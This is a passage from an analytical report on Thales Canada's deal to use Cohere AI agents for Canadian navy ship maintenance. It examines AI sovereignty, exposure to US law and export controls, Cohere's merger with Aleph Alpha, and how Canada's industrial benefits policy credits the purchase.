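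Cohere's ownership is mixed as well. The same release lists the American technology companies Nvidia, AMD, Salesforce, Oracle and Cisco, or their investment arms, among Cohere's investors. Canadian investors include two pension managers, PSP Investments and HOOPP, and BDC, a federal development bank. The companies gave no percentages, so the list doesn't show whether Canadians own most of Cohere. "Canadian-controlled" would be easier to defend than "Canadian-owned", because Cohere has its main headquarters in Toronto and must keep a headquarters in Canada as a condition of the federal investment.

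The EU is drafting a much tougher standard. Stan (2026), in *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*, describes four tiers of sovereignty in the planned Cloud and AI Development Act. The highest requires EU ownership and control, staff who are EU nationals, and independence from the jurisdiction of other countries. Thales Canada would fail an equivalent rule that required Canadian ownership and control.

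The navy was already relying on a foreign-owned company to keep these ships at sea, and adding a Canadian language model to that company's work doesn't make the whole service Canadian. That doesn't make French ownership a serious danger. France is a NATO ally, and Canada knew who owned Thales when it chose the company for AJISS in 2017 and MWAV in 2023.

### The case for a Canadian supplier

The main evidence for buying AI from domestic suppliers comes from 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the American company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Nolan described the measure as a move to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos.

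For 19 days, a US government decision kept customers from using models they had been paying for, regardless of Anthropic's intentions. A foreign navy that had built its maintenance planning around one of those models would have had to replace it at short notice, with no vote in the United States and probably no right of appeal there.

Some Canadians had worried about this for a while. Vass Bednar of the Canadian SHIELD Institute, a policy think tank, told BetaKit in 2025 that during the trade war the US could bully an American technology company into temporarily switching off cloud services for Canadian businesses and public services. After June 2026, that scenario was harder to dismiss.

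Gomez told Nolan that once a customer has installed Cohere's software on computers with no internet connection, Cohere has no remote access and can't revoke the service. Riehl (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, names Cohere and the French company Mistral as the only leading AI labs based outside the US and China.

But the argument combines two different remedies, choosing a Canadian company and installing the model locally:

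| | The supplier hosts the model | The navy runs its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| American supplier | The US can cut off access at once | The copy keeps running, but the US can block new versions |
| Canadian supplier | The US can't simply order the supplier to stop, but may be able to stop an American host | The copy keeps running, and new versions depend on Cohere and Canada |

Installing the model locally provides most of the protection. It would have protected the navy in June 2026 whatever the supplier's nationality, because the US government can't remove a file from a computer in Halifax. However, Anthropic and OpenAI don't normally let customers install their best models, so a navy that insists on having its own copy has to choose among openly available models and those from companies such as Cohere.

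The supplier's nationality matters more over a longer period. AJISS could last until 2052 if Canada uses all the extensions, and a 2026 model will be out of date by then. The navy will need new versions, corrections and engineers who know the product. The Canadian government has more influence over a company in Toronto than over one in San Francisco, and a Canadian company is less exposed to American export controls.

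The June withdrawal is also weaker evidence for this project than for sovereign AI in general. It affected only Anthropic's two most advanced models, and drafting parts requests probably doesn't require the most advanced model. The navy could also have managed without the agents for 19 days with little disruption. And Cohere's models are well behind the leading American ones, so the navy would accept somewhat worse results every day in return for protection against a rare event. That seems a reasonable trade for software that reads warships' repair records, but it would be a poor one for many civilian offices.

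### American servers, law and chips

The best-known objection to Cohere's claim concerns a data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. The federal government pledged $240 million to Cohere for computing power under its $2-billion Sovereign AI Compute Strategy. BetaKit reported in 2025 that Cohere would be one of the tenants in the Cambridge building, which has three American owners, and that the American company CoreWeave would run it. The Canada Pension Plan's investment board had lent the owners $450 million.

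The opinion piece in BetaKit uses this project to distinguish where infrastructure is located from who controls it. The building is in Ontario and adds computing capacity there, so it meets the government's informal standard for sovereignty. But CoreWeave, which operates it, is subject to US jurisdiction and has much of the practical control. The author considers the choice commercially rational and blames a federal standard that rewards companies for being present in Canada but ignores who has the final say.

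The legal concern is mainly about two American laws, the CLOUD Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). In some circumstances, they let US authorities obtain data from servers in Canada that American companies own. As far back as 2020, according to BetaKit, a federal white paper singled out FISA as the main threat to Canada's control of its data.

American cloud companies reply that they examine such requests closely and that customers can hold their own encryption keys. But Microsoft admitted in France in 2025 that it could not guarantee to keep French citizens' data from US agencies. Encryption also helps less with AI than with storage. For an AI agent to summarise a repair history, the host's computer has to decrypt the record, and protecting it while it is decrypted takes special hardware.

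Cohere may itself be exposed to US court orders. The October release on WebWire lists San Francisco, Toronto and Germany as its global headquarters. A company with a headquarters in California has staff and assets there, so a US court could plausibly order it to produce data it controls. This would be a risk for customers whose records are on Cohere's servers, even if no American company runs those servers.

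Chips are the hardest dependence to remove. Canadian telecoms companies advertise sovereign data centres, but BetaKit found in 2025 that Telus was using hardware from Nvidia and Bell was using hardware from Groq, both American companies. US export controls can delay such purchases. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), reports that Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of controls on Nvidia chips.

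No middle-sized country can afford to replace all of this. A group of European technology companies estimates that a full set of European infrastructure would cost €300 billion over ten years, while US trade groups put it at closer to €5 trillion. Both groups have an interest in the figure they give, but even the lower one is far more than Canada could spend to make AI for naval paperwork independent of Nvidia.

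### What could reach an air-gapped computer

Most of the critics' case is about rented computers. Much less of it applies to a model on the navy's own air-gapped machines:

| Concern | Computers run by an American company | The navy's own air-gapped computers |
|---|---|---|
| A US demand for data | The operator may have to hand over records | An American host has no records to hand over |
| A US order to stop the service | Can take effect at once | Can't stop the installed copy |
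| A block on new versions | The model goes out of date | The same |
| Foreign shareholders | May influence Cohere's prices and plans | The same |
| Limits on chip exports | The operator may struggle to expand | Existing chips keep working, but replacements may be hard to get |

The Cambridge data centre would then affect the navy only indirectly. If Cohere trains a model there and the navy later installs a copy, the navy's records never pass through CoreWeave's computers. The US could obtain a copy of the model by demanding it, but anyone can already download Command A+. A dispute that closed the building could delay Cohere's next model by months, but the navy's agents would keep working in the meantime.

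An air gap therefore protects against sudden dangers but not slower ones, such as a shareholder who wants Cohere to drop its defence business or a ban on selling Nvidia chips to Canada. These would cause trouble over years, which gives the navy time to look for another supplier, provided it has kept its records in a form that other software can read.

There are also ways around an air gap. Thales might keep copies of the same records on ordinary office computers, in which case isolating the AI would protect very little. Someone might carry error logs out on a disk to get help with a fault. The licence could also be a problem. Cohere's customers use a licence key to download its software, and if the software were set to expire on a fixed date, it would stop working even without a network connection. Gomez's statement that Cohere can't revoke service suggests this wouldn't happen, but the navy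 should have that in writing. Command A+ has an open licence, so the bigger question is whether the navy could keep using North, the platform around the model.

All this depends on an air gap, which nobody has promised. Zhang spoke only of "disconnected environments", and a disconnected system isn't necessarily air-gapped. A patrol ship that loses its satellite link for a week is disconnected, but drafts, records and software updates can travel over the link whenever it is working.

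If the system runs in a commercial cloud, the operator is quite likely to be American. In 2025, the federal government's shortlist of approved cloud suppliers had seven American companies and one Canadian company, ThinkOn, according to BetaKit. The public would learn more about the system's sovereignty from the operator's name than from anything Cohere and Thales Canada have said so far.

### The merger with Aleph Alpha

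Cohere's nationality is about to become more complicated because it plans to combine with Germany's Aleph Alpha, which also sells to governments and regulated industries. Cohere announced the plan on 24 April 2026, and on 16 September Gomez said at a conference in Montreal that the two companies had agreed on terms.

The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) traces the two countries' cooperation to a joint statement on 8 December 2025, the day Thales and Cohere announced their partnership. Both countries' digital ministers attended the April announcement in Berlin.

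The companies call the deal a merger, but it is closer to a takeover. Cohere's shareholders are to receive about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%, according to The Star's *Canadian AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe* (2026). Riehl gives the other main terms:

- The company keeps the name Cohere and will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, with a research centre in Heidelberg.
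- It will have more than 1,000 employees.
- Ilhan Scheer, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, becomes chief operating officer, and its co-founder Samuel Weinbach becomes chief research officer.
- Schwarz Group, the German owner of the Lidl supermarkets, invests €500 million ($800 million).

Gomez remains chief executive. The deal needed regulatory approval, and Cohere expected to complete it before the end of 2026. Stan reported on 5 October that the deal had not closed. It is unclear whether regulators have approved it since.

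Schwarz will be an important partner but not a controlling one. Its stake of more than 20% in Aleph Alpha (The Decoder, 2026) would become about 2% of the combined company. If its €500 million buys ordinary shares at Cohere's October valuation of $35.7 billion, that adds roughly another 2%. Schwarz may get more influence from its cloud business, STACKIT, which is to host Cohere's AI systems, than from its shares. That would matter to the navy only if the navy's own agents ran on STACKIT, which seems very unlikely.

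#### The promised safeguards

When Cohere (2026) announced the September agreement, it promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty", which could mean anything from a government veto over a foreign takeover to a rule about where researchers work. Cohere's finance chief, Francois Chadwick, was slightly more specific in April, when he committed the company to working with European infrastructure and meeting Europe's sovereignty requirements (quoted in Tech.eu's *Aleph Alpha to be acquired by Cohere*, 2026).

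Chadwick's promise shows a difficulty with having two home countries. If European rules come to require EU ownership and control for the most sensitive public work, Cohere would have to put part of its business under European control to qualify, but the Canadian government wants the company to stay Canadian. Separate subsidiaries might satisfy both, with German staff serving German ministries and Canadian staff serving the navy, but someone would still have to decide what goes into the model they share.

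Cohere could give the navy a useful safeguard by promising to deliver the model and everything needed to run it if a foreign buyer took over the company or another government blocked its exports. It could also promise that only staff with Canadian clearance would work on the navy's system. Neither promise would need a special corporate structure, and Thales could have put both into its 2025 contract with Cohere.

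#### What the merger changes for the navy

The merger makes the claim "developed in Canada, by Canadians" harder to defend. Once it closes, a German research chief will oversee the models, and some of the research will be done in Heidelberg. German export rules could then also apply to some of the software. Germany is an ally with little reason to obstruct the Canadian navy, so the practical risk is small, but it is the kind of risk Canada is trying to avoid by buying from Cohere.

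One benefit is that a larger company is less likely to fail or to sell itself to an American competitor. Gomez also values Aleph Alpha's experience with small language models, according to Heise's *AI Collaboration*. A smaller model would be easier to run on a ship's server, but it would need careful testing because small models did especially badly on work orders in the IBM maintenance tests.

The navy may have to compete with larger customers for Cohere's attention. The German government is set to become a major customer, according to The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* (2026), and the European market is much larger than Canada's. If the navy's agents and a German ministry's develop faults at the same time, Cohere's Toronto headquarters doesn't guarantee that its engineers will help the navy first. A support contract with fixed response times would give the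 navy more assurance.

### Whether dependence falls or moves

In the Stanford brief, the most useful outside check on such promises, Meinhardt and colleagues reviewed what five large American companies and a range of smaller firms around the world sell as sovereign AI. They concluded that the American products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence, and that the smaller firms also rely on foreign chips, cloud services or models. They used public information and did not test any product. They mention Cohere only briefly, as an example of companies forming alliances across borders.

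The institute behind the brief has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, and one of the four researchers is a consultant to Google. The brief is fairly critical of those companies' products, which counts in its favour. Its advice that governments will have to accept some dependence on American suppliers suits the donors, but it is also hard to dispute while Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips.

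Meinhardt and colleagues sort the large cloud companies' products into three tiers of sovereignty. In the weakest, the American company runs the cloud and adds technical controls on the data. In the middle tier, a local company runs the cloud on American technology. The strongest is a disconnected system on the customer's premises, with security-cleared local staff. Their examples of the middle tier include S3NS, a French cloud company that uses Google's technology and is majority-owned by Thales. So Thales has experience selling sovereign cloud services built on American technology, and a product it calls "sovereign" isn't necessarily in the strongest tier.

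For the navy project, the answer depends on which dependence one has in mind:

- **Access to records** falls if the agents run on isolated Canadian computers. It could rise if they run in a commercial cloud, because a further company would then hold the data.
- **Sudden shutdown** was not a risk before, since the planners had no agents to lose. A locally installed system keeps that risk low, while a hosted one creates it.
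- **New versions** depend on Cohere instead of an American lab. This moves the dependence to a company that Canada can influence.
- **Chips** remain American.
- **Thales** probably becomes harder to replace.

The navy's actual alternative in 2025 was to have no AI agents, so comparing the project with an American lab makes it look better than it should. Any AI system adds a dependence the navy did not have before, though a sovereign system adds a smaller one. That dependence is worth accepting if the agents save enough time, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

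Canada's growing reliance on Thales is easy to overlook because it doesn't involve AI companies or the US government. In ten years, Canada may want another contractor to support the patrol ships. By then, AI agents may have drafted thousands of work orders, and Thales staff may have written the instructions, connected the databases and corrected the model's recurring errors. If Thales owns all of this, a competitor would have to start again, and the navy would have a strong reason to stay with Thales.

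Meinhardt and colleagues recommend openly available models as one way to avoid being tied to a supplier. Command A+ would qualify, but the model may be the easiest part to replace. The navy would also need the right to give a new contractor the agents' instructions, the connections to its databases, the test cases and the complete history of drafts and corrections. Government lawyers can write that right into a task order, which would cost much less at the start of the project than after ten years.

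## Industrial benefits owed on defence contracts

Thales plans to count its contract with Cohere towards the business it must do in Canada, Jennifer Tumminio of Thales told Hemmadi in December 2025. The Industrial and Technological Benefits (ITB) Policy requires the winner of a large defence contract to do business in Canada equal to the contract's value. That business can be unrelated to what the military is buying. For example, a company that sells Canada imported radars can meet its obligation by buying aircraft parts in Quebec or paying for university research.

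The government announced the policy in 2014 to replace a similar one from 1986, according to the federal industry department's *Evaluation of the Industrial and Technological Benefits Policy* (2020). That department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), ran the policy until 16 July 2026, when the new Defence Investment Agency took over, according to the agency's slides in DIGITAL's *Inside the Prime Ecosystem* (2026).

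### How Canada sets the obligation

The policy covers defence and Coast Guard purchases above $100 million if trade agreements don't apply to them or if the government invokes a national security exception. Officials decide case by case whether to apply it to defence contracts between $25 million and $100 million. ISED's overview of the policy, *Industrial and Technological Benefits (ITB)*, explains that bidders must also submit an economic plan called a Value Proposition, which officials score alongside price and technical quality. The plan typically accounts for 10% to 20% of the score, according to DIGITAL's *Industrial Technological Benefits Orientation Presentation* (2026).

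ISED's standard contract terms, *ITB - Model Terms and Conditions*, require the contractor to do eligible business worth at least 100% of the contract price, including any options Canada exercises, and normally at least 15% with small and medium-sized businesses. The contractor has until one year after the work ends to do this. Its parent, sister companies and main suppliers can do some of the business, but the contractor remains responsible for all of it. In principle, Thales Canada's parent could buy Cohere's software for use in Paris, and Thales Canada could count the purchase toward its obligation.

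### What earns credit

Direct business is part of the work under the contract, and indirect business is anything else. AI agents for the patrol ships would be direct business under AJISS. Cohere software that Thales bought for its civil aviation work would be indirect.

Canada gives credit only for Canadian content. To value a purchase, officials start with the selling price and subtract taxes, imported goods and services, licence fees paid abroad, government funding, and pay for people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. In DIGITAL's example, a contractor that buys $3.7 million of drive sprockets for tanks with 67% Canadian content earns $2.479 million of credit.

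Canadian content is harder to assess for software than for manufactured parts. Profit taxed in Canada and the wages of a Canadian engineer in Toronto count towards it, but the wages of a researcher in London and the cost of an imported Nvidia chip don't. Public money doesn't count either, such as the federal contribution of up to $240 million to Cohere's $725-million computing project (Government of Canada, 2025). Cohere has offices in five foreign cities, so its Canadian content could well be below 90%.

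Some activities earn more credit than they cost. A dollar of cash for university research earns five dollars of credit, and a dollar for research at a small company can earn nine.

The business must also pass several tests, two of which bear directly on the Cohere contract:

- Causality. An obligation to Canada, current or expected, must be part of the reason for the deal. Business that the company "probably would have" done without one doesn't qualify.
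- Incrementality. The business must involve new work in Canada. If a contractor makes indirect purchases from an existing supplier, it normally gets credit only for the amount above its average over the previous three years. This calculation doesn't apply to direct business.

Contractors report their claims every year, and officials check them before giving credit. Totals are public, but the government protects commercially confidential details. The terms strongly encourage contractors to publish individual deals, so Thales could probably say how much credit it is claiming for Cohere.

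If a contractor falls short, Canada can withhold payments, and at the end it can normally charge damages of 10% of the shortfall, or 20% for unmet promises in the Value Proposition. Total penalties can't exceed 10% of the contract price. This limits how much the policy can change a company's behaviour. If a contractor cared only about the 10% damages, it would choose a Canadian supplier over an equally good foreign one only if the Canadian supplier cost no more than about 11% extra. In practice, the contractor may also worry about its reputation, because Canada can publish the contractor's record of meeting obligations.

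### The 2026 reforms

The government rewrote the terms in 2026 as part of its new defence industrial strategy. The law firm Gowling WLG describes the aim as moving from checking compliance towards judging results. Several of the changes could affect a deal like Cohere's:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Canadian Company Boost | A direct purchase with at least 70% Canadian content counts as 100%, unless the supplier is a subsidiary of the contractor or of another company contributing to the obligation |
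| Double credit | Direct purchases that qualify for the boost earn twice as much if the supplier is small |
| New mid-sized category | Companies with up to 500 employees can get some of the small-business advantages for up to five years |
| Strategic Investment Transaction | At least $5 million invested in new Canadian capacity can earn up to five times its value |
| Skills training | Cash for training earns five times its value, or ten times for Indigenous people |

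The government also raised the policy's minimum contract size from $20 million to $25 million, a change Gowling WLG had listed among the proposals.

The boost makes the credit jump at 70% Canadian content. At 67%, the sprockets count for $2.479 million of credit, but at 70% they would count for the full $3.7 million. This gives a supplier just below 70% a strong reason to move a little work to Canada. A supplier already at 75% gets no extra credit for moving more.

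It is unclear whether the new rules apply to Thales's existing contracts. AJISS dates from 2017, so its terms are probably closer to those in ISED's *Industrial and Technological Benefits (ITB) Terms and Conditions* (2016).

### How much Thales still owes

Hemmadi reported in December 2025 that, by the government's latest estimates, Thales had met most of its obligations but still had about $21.3 million to make up. An official table by contractor from ISED gives a fuller but probably older picture (in millions of dollars, rounded):

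| Thales contract | Obligation | Completed | In progress | Not yet identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AJISS | 217.9 | 175.8 | 0 | 42.1 |
| Military radars | 141.3 | 107.3 | 34.0 | 0 |
| Submarine periscopes | 11.1 | 11.1 | 0 | 0 |
| MWAV | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 370.6 | 294.5 | 34.0 | 42.1 |

The table is undated. It is probably older than Hemmadi's figure, because contractors usually fill such gaps over time, but the two numbers may measure different things. The comparable figure in the table is $42.1 million if the $21.3 million is only business that Thales had yet to identify, or $76.1 million if it includes business in progress.

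The newest official totals, in ISED's *Contractor progress*, date from 21 April 2025. Contractors owed $83.8 billion, of which they had completed $40.1 billion and had not yet identified work for $23.4 billion. Thales's balance is a tiny part of that total. It is also small compared with the $432 million in orders that Thales's Canadian organisations placed worldwide in 2025, according to Thales Canada (2026).

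The $21.3 million balance could still rise, because the obligations on some maintenance contracts reflect the work done so far and can increase each year, according to ISED. That would explain why MWAV, worth up to $450 million in its first five years, is listed with an obligation of only $402,296. Thales will owe more as the navy orders more. According to the table, Thales has until September 2030 to meet its AJISS obligation, which suggests that officials expected work under that contract to continue well beyond 2025.

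### How much Cohere business would clear the balance

If 90% of a purchase counts as Canadian content and no multiplier applies, Thales would need to buy $23.7 million of software and services from Cohere to earn $21.3 million of credit ($21.3 million / 0.9). The actual value of Cohere's contract is unknown, so it could cover the whole balance or hardly any of it. The amount needed also depends on which rules apply:

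| Assumptions | Purchases needed |
|---|---|
| 60% Canadian content, no boost | $35.5 million |
| 90% Canadian content, no boost | $23.7 million |
| At least 70% Canadian content, with the 2026 boost | $21.3 million |
| The same, with double credit | $10.7 million |

The case in the last row is possible. Cohere had 450 employees when the partnership began, so it may have fitted the new mid-sized category, and under the terms double credit "may apply" to such companies. Cohere will have more than 1,000 employees after the merger with Aleph Alpha, and it isn't clear how the five-year allowance would apply to a company that grows that quickly.

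An investment could meet the remaining obligation for even less money. Under the 2026 terms, $5 million in cash for research that builds a new capacity at Cohere could earn $25 million of credit. The reported value of benefits can therefore be several times the amount actually spent.

If the purchases are part of the October 2026 task order, they may also add to what Thales owes. Under the model terms, an increase in the contract price raises the obligation by the same amount. Suppose the navy pays Thales an extra $10 million for the AI work, and Thales spends all of it in Canada with 90% Canadian content. Thales earns $9 million of credit but owes another $10 million, so its balance rises from $21.3 million to $22.3 million. With the 2026 boost on all of that spending, the balance would stay at $21.3 million.

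Cohere's work would reduce the old balance if Thales paid for it with money it was already due to receive under AJISS, or used the software in its other businesses. The companies haven't said how they will pay for the work, so Tumminio's statement that the contract will help Thales meet its obligations is plausible but impossible to check.

### Whether the policy caused the purchase

To get credit, Thales must certify that its obligations were part of the reason for the deal. But the companies say the agents will make ship support faster and more efficient, which would be a good reason to buy them even without the obligations. Vanguard described developing sovereign AI as a "strategic priority" for Thales Canada. If that is right, Thales might have bought something similar anyway.

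The obligation and Thales's own need for AI could both have led to the partnership. Most plausibly, Thales wanted language models for its support work regardless of the policy, and the policy helped Cohere win the contract over a foreign supplier such as Mistral, which is French like Thales.

The benefit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose Thales buys $10 million of software from Cohere with 90% Canadian content, but would otherwise have paid its own AI staff in Montreal $6 million to build a similar system. Thales can claim $9 million of credit, but the Canadian economy gains only $3 million of new business. If Thales would otherwise have used a French model with no Canadian work, the gain is the full $9 million.

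The tests are weakest for direct business, especially ship maintenance. Much of the work on a patrol ship in Halifax has to happen in Halifax, whoever holds the contract. Thales can still count that work toward its obligation because direct business is exempt from the three-year comparison. The radar contract is a better test of the policy. Lockheed Martin, an American company, makes those radars (Government of Canada, 2021), so Thales probably had to find much more of the matching business outside the contract.

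In ISED's table, the period in which Thales's business could count toward its AJISS obligation starts in August 2012, five years before it won the contract. The rules let companies act in expectation of an obligation and bank extra credit from earlier contracts. But the earlier the business took place, the harder it is to believe that the AJISS contract caused it.

### One sale or a lasting gain

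Even business that the policy did cause can have little lasting benefit. Most of the cost of software is in writing it. If Thales pays for a standard licence to North, which is already written, Cohere gets revenue and perhaps hires a few people to support the customer, but it doesn't necessarily learn or own anything new. A licence renewal could earn as much credit as the same amount spent on new engineering.

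The sums could still matter to Cohere. Purchases of $23.7 million in one year would have been almost 9% of the US$200 million in annual recurring revenue it reported in 2025.

A lasting gain would be easier to recognise in a few years. If Cohere's engineers learn to connect agents to a warship's maintenance records, they could use that skill for other customers. If Cohere owns the resulting software, it could sell it to other navies without Thales's permission. The government's terms include a similar arrangement, the World Product Mandate, which gives a Canadian company sole responsibility for designing, making and marketing a product at home and abroad. Nobody has said that Cohere has such a mandate for naval maintenance agents.

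The planned joint research is more promising than the software purchase, provided that Cohere, not Thales Canada's parent, owns some of the results.

### Evidence on the policy as a whole

ISED's *ITB Annual Report 2025* (2025) estimates that the policy contributes more than $5 billion to GDP and 40,400 jobs a year. ISED based the estimate on the business it had credited from 2019 to 2023 and Statistics Canada's figures on how spending in one industry affects others. The companies and institutions that received the business account for only $2.4 billion of the GDP, their suppliers for $1.5 billion, and spending by employees for $1.1 billion.

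These estimates include all activity connected with the policy, whether or not the policy caused it. ISED adjusted for multipliers and Canadian content, but the method it describes doesn't subtract business that contractors would have done anyway. If that were half of the business, the effect would be about $2.5 billion and 20,200 jobs. Some of those workers would also have found other jobs without the policy.

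Cohere's contract appears unusual in the same data, in which aerospace accounts for 49% of the business, marine work for 29% and information technology for less than 1%. The policy's record with aircraft parts may therefore be of little use in predicting its effect on AI.

In 2024, Auditor General Karen Hogan's team found that ISED lacked clear rules for applying the policy and did not track obligations, benefits and jobs well, according to *Defence contractors have promised to invest billions in Canada* (Reevely, 2025). The team also warned that even the records of what contractors owed and had done were unreliable. Thales's $21.3 million figure calls for caution too, because it comes from the same department.

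Companies that have received money through the policy disagree about it. Solace Power, a Newfoundland company that transmits electricity without wires, is getting $10.3 million from Boeing in connection with Canada's new patrol aircraft. Colin Ryan, a Solace executive, told Reevely that the policy had been "transformative" and had helped the company develop its technology much faster.

Sheldon Fernandez ran the AI company DarwinAI, which received US$750,000 from Lockheed Martin early in the pandemic to adapt its inspection software to chest X-rays. Federal approval took about two months. DarwinAI later hoped for several million dollars linked to a new Lockheed Martin contract, but Lockheed couldn't say when it would close the deal. DarwinAI was running out of cash and decided it couldn't depend on the industrial benefits policy. Michael Smith of the defence investment firm One9 said waits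 of 12 to 18 months were typical.

Smith also objected to the limits on venture capital. A contractor can meet only 5% of its obligation this way, and each dollar invested earns five dollars of credit, so a $500-million contract leads to at most $5 million of investment. One9 would gain from a higher limit, but the arithmetic is right. Although multipliers attract money to activities the government values, they also reduce the amount a contractor has to spend.

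Taxpayers may also pay for some of the benefits. A bidder that expects to spend more to use Canadian suppliers can add the extra cost to its price. The higher price may be worth paying for a skill Canada wants to keep, but the navy then gets less ship maintenance for its money.

The policy is easiest to justify when it gives a small company its first large customer. Cohere was already worth US$7 billion by December 2025 and didn't need that kind of help. Unlike DarwinAI, it could also wait for federal approval.

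### Foreign contractors with Canadian operations

When the partnership became public, BetaKit noted criticism of federal decisions that subsidise foreign companies with Canadian operations. Thales Canada is one such company, but "subsidise" doesn't quite describe its navy contracts. Canada pays Thales to maintain ships, and the ITB Policy requires Thales to provide industrial benefits in return. Canadian-owned contractors have the same duty, as *The Industrial and Technological Benefits Policy*, a 2022 analysis of contractors' obligations, notes.

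The critics' argument about who counts as Canadian is stronger. Under the model terms, a Canadian company is one that is incorporated in Canada and does business there, regardless of who owns it. Canadian content depends mostly on where people work and pay tax. A foreign contractor can therefore meet much of its obligation through a Canadian subsidiary, while the profits and intellectual property belong to the parent abroad. This still employs Canadians, but it may deny Canadian-owned competitors the chance to grow.

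The main reply is that foreign contractors let Canadian suppliers work on programmes they couldn't win alone. Thales works with more than 170 Canadian suppliers on its two navy contracts. Across the whole policy, ISED counted 438 small and medium-sized businesses among 712 recipients, and 40% of the value of their work came from joining global supply chains. A small parts maker that can't bid to maintain a fleet can sell to a company that can, and perhaps later to that company's factories abroad.

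For Cohere, this reply is partly right. Thales runs the support contract and has the ships' maintenance data, so an AI company would struggle to automate that work without Thales. Thales also supplies other navies, which could become customers for the same software. But Cohere already sells to governments itself, and there is no sign yet that Thales has introduced Cohere to a foreign navy. A sale to a foreign navy would be much better evidence for the reply than the number of Canadian suppliers.

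The 2026 reforms address part of the complaint. Thales can get the Canadian Company Boost for buying from Cohere but not for giving the work to its own subsidiary. But a Canadian subsidiary of an unrelated American software company could still qualify. The law firm BLG (2026) reports that Canada intends to require multinational suppliers to do more of their work with "Canadian-controlled firms", a stricter standard. Cohere would probably meet it today, though its merger could make that less clear.

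## Cohere's place in Canada's defence industry

The ITB Policy gave Thales a reason to buy from a Canadian company. Since 2025, the federal government has been strengthening that reason by spending far more on defence and trying to keep more of the money in Canada. It has also agreed to buy part of Cohere.

### Defence spending and buying Canadian

Canada reached NATO's old spending target of 2% of GDP in the 2025–26 fiscal year. The allies had already agreed in June 2025 to spend 5% by 2035, with 3.5% for the armed forces and the rest for related needs such as infrastructure and industry. To go from 2% to 3.5%, Canada would have to spend 75% more on its forces even if its economy didn't grow.

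Prime Minister Mark Carney said that same month that Canada should stop sending three-quarters of its defence capital spending to the United States. The government's defence industrial strategy, published in February 2026, set a target of awarding 70% of defence contracts to Canadian firms within ten years. As The Logic reported, the government has also promised to buy more dual-use technologies from Canadian firms. These have both civilian and military uses, and include AI and quantum computing.

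The 70% target is easier to meet than it sounds if "Canadian firm" means any company incorporated in Canada, as it does under the ITB terms. Thales Canada would then count as a Canadian firm, and the navy's task order would help Canada reach the target even if Thales passed none of the money on to Cohere.

The Buy Canadian Policy, which took effect in December 2025, gives priority to Canadian suppliers and materials in large federal purchases, at first those worth at least $25 million. According to a banner above *PR8770_W7701-237777 Applications of AI in cyber mission assurance*, a notice on the federal procurement site CanadaBuys, the policy aims to "protect, build, and transform Canadian industries". It probably did little for Cohere directly, since the company's published federal contracts are far below that threshold. It matters more to companies that bid on ship and aircraft contracts,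 because it shows them what the government wants in a bid.

### Which of Cohere's agreements are paid work

Cohere has signed many agreements with governments and defence companies, but only some of them are sales.

| Date | Other party | Kind of agreement | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not public | Communications Security Establishment | Paid work | Secret |
| August 2025 | Federal government | Exploratory, non-binding | None |
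| November 2025 | Shared Services Canada | Paid, 12 months | $339,000 |
| December 2025 | Thales Canada | Partnership, with a navy task since October 2026 | Not public |
| January 2026 | TKMS | Partnership concerning submarines | Not public |
| March 2026 | Saab | Partnership concerning surveillance aircraft | Not public |
| March 2026 | Shared Services Canada | Paid, 12 months | $1,356,000 |
| 2026 | ISED, the federal industry department | Paid, 12 months, after a trial | $965,790 |
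| May 2026 | Calian | Partnership to add North to Calian's systems | Not public |
| June 2026 | Quebec government | Exploratory | None reported |

The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) announced the August memorandum, in which the government and Cohere agreed to "explore opportunities" to use AI in the public service. The government had not yet awarded any contracts through the memorandum, according to BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses*, though ISED's IT unit was already testing Cohere's models. The Quebec memorandum similarly aims to explore the use of AI in the province's public service, according to McLauchlan's *Cohere signs exploratory AI agreement with Québec government* (2026).

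Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, told The Logic in December 2025 that such memoranda "are leading toward contracts". The federal memorandum led to one, recorded in CanadaBuys' *PR22111*, under which ISED bought a year of North. The Logic called this the first large-scale deployment to follow the memorandum.

The other two published contracts are with Shared Services Canada, which runs the government's computer systems. The first, in Shared Services Canada's *Contract Details*, is worth $300,000 before Ontario's 13% sales tax and pays for models in CanChat, the government's in-house AI assistant. The second, in Shared Services Canada's *Contract Details* for March 2026, is worth four times as much, $1.2 million before tax, and has the same description, a software licence and maintenance fee. The government probably bought more of the same thing, which suggests that it was using the models.

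The three contracts total about $2.7 million, and the government awarded all of them without a competition. They show that federal departments are willing to pay for Cohere's software, but not that it beat a rival's. The CanadaBuys notice about cyber mission assurance records a single $4.6-million AI contract for Thales Digital Solutions, so on the published record, Thales sells more AI to the federal government than Cohere does.

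The Logic's *Cohere had contract with Canadian cyber intelligence agency, documents reveal* reported that Cohere had sold services to the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic spy agency. The agency refused to describe the work, citing national security. The sale is some evidence that Cohere's security is good, because a spy agency is a demanding customer, but the work could have been anything from a short trial to a system that analysts use every day.

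Cohere's agreements with defence companies involve the armed forces less directly. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Calian to work with Cohere on AI tools for defence* that Calian, an Ottawa technology services firm, plans to add North to its military operations and training systems, and that its venture arm will help small defence firms adopt Cohere's AI. Calian is also setting up labs to develop technology with smaller companies in areas including intelligence and targeting, though Hemmadi did not report that Cohere would take part in the targeting work.

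Of the partnerships with defence companies, only the one with Thales has produced an announced task for the Canadian forces.

### Why foreign bidders want a Canadian AI partner

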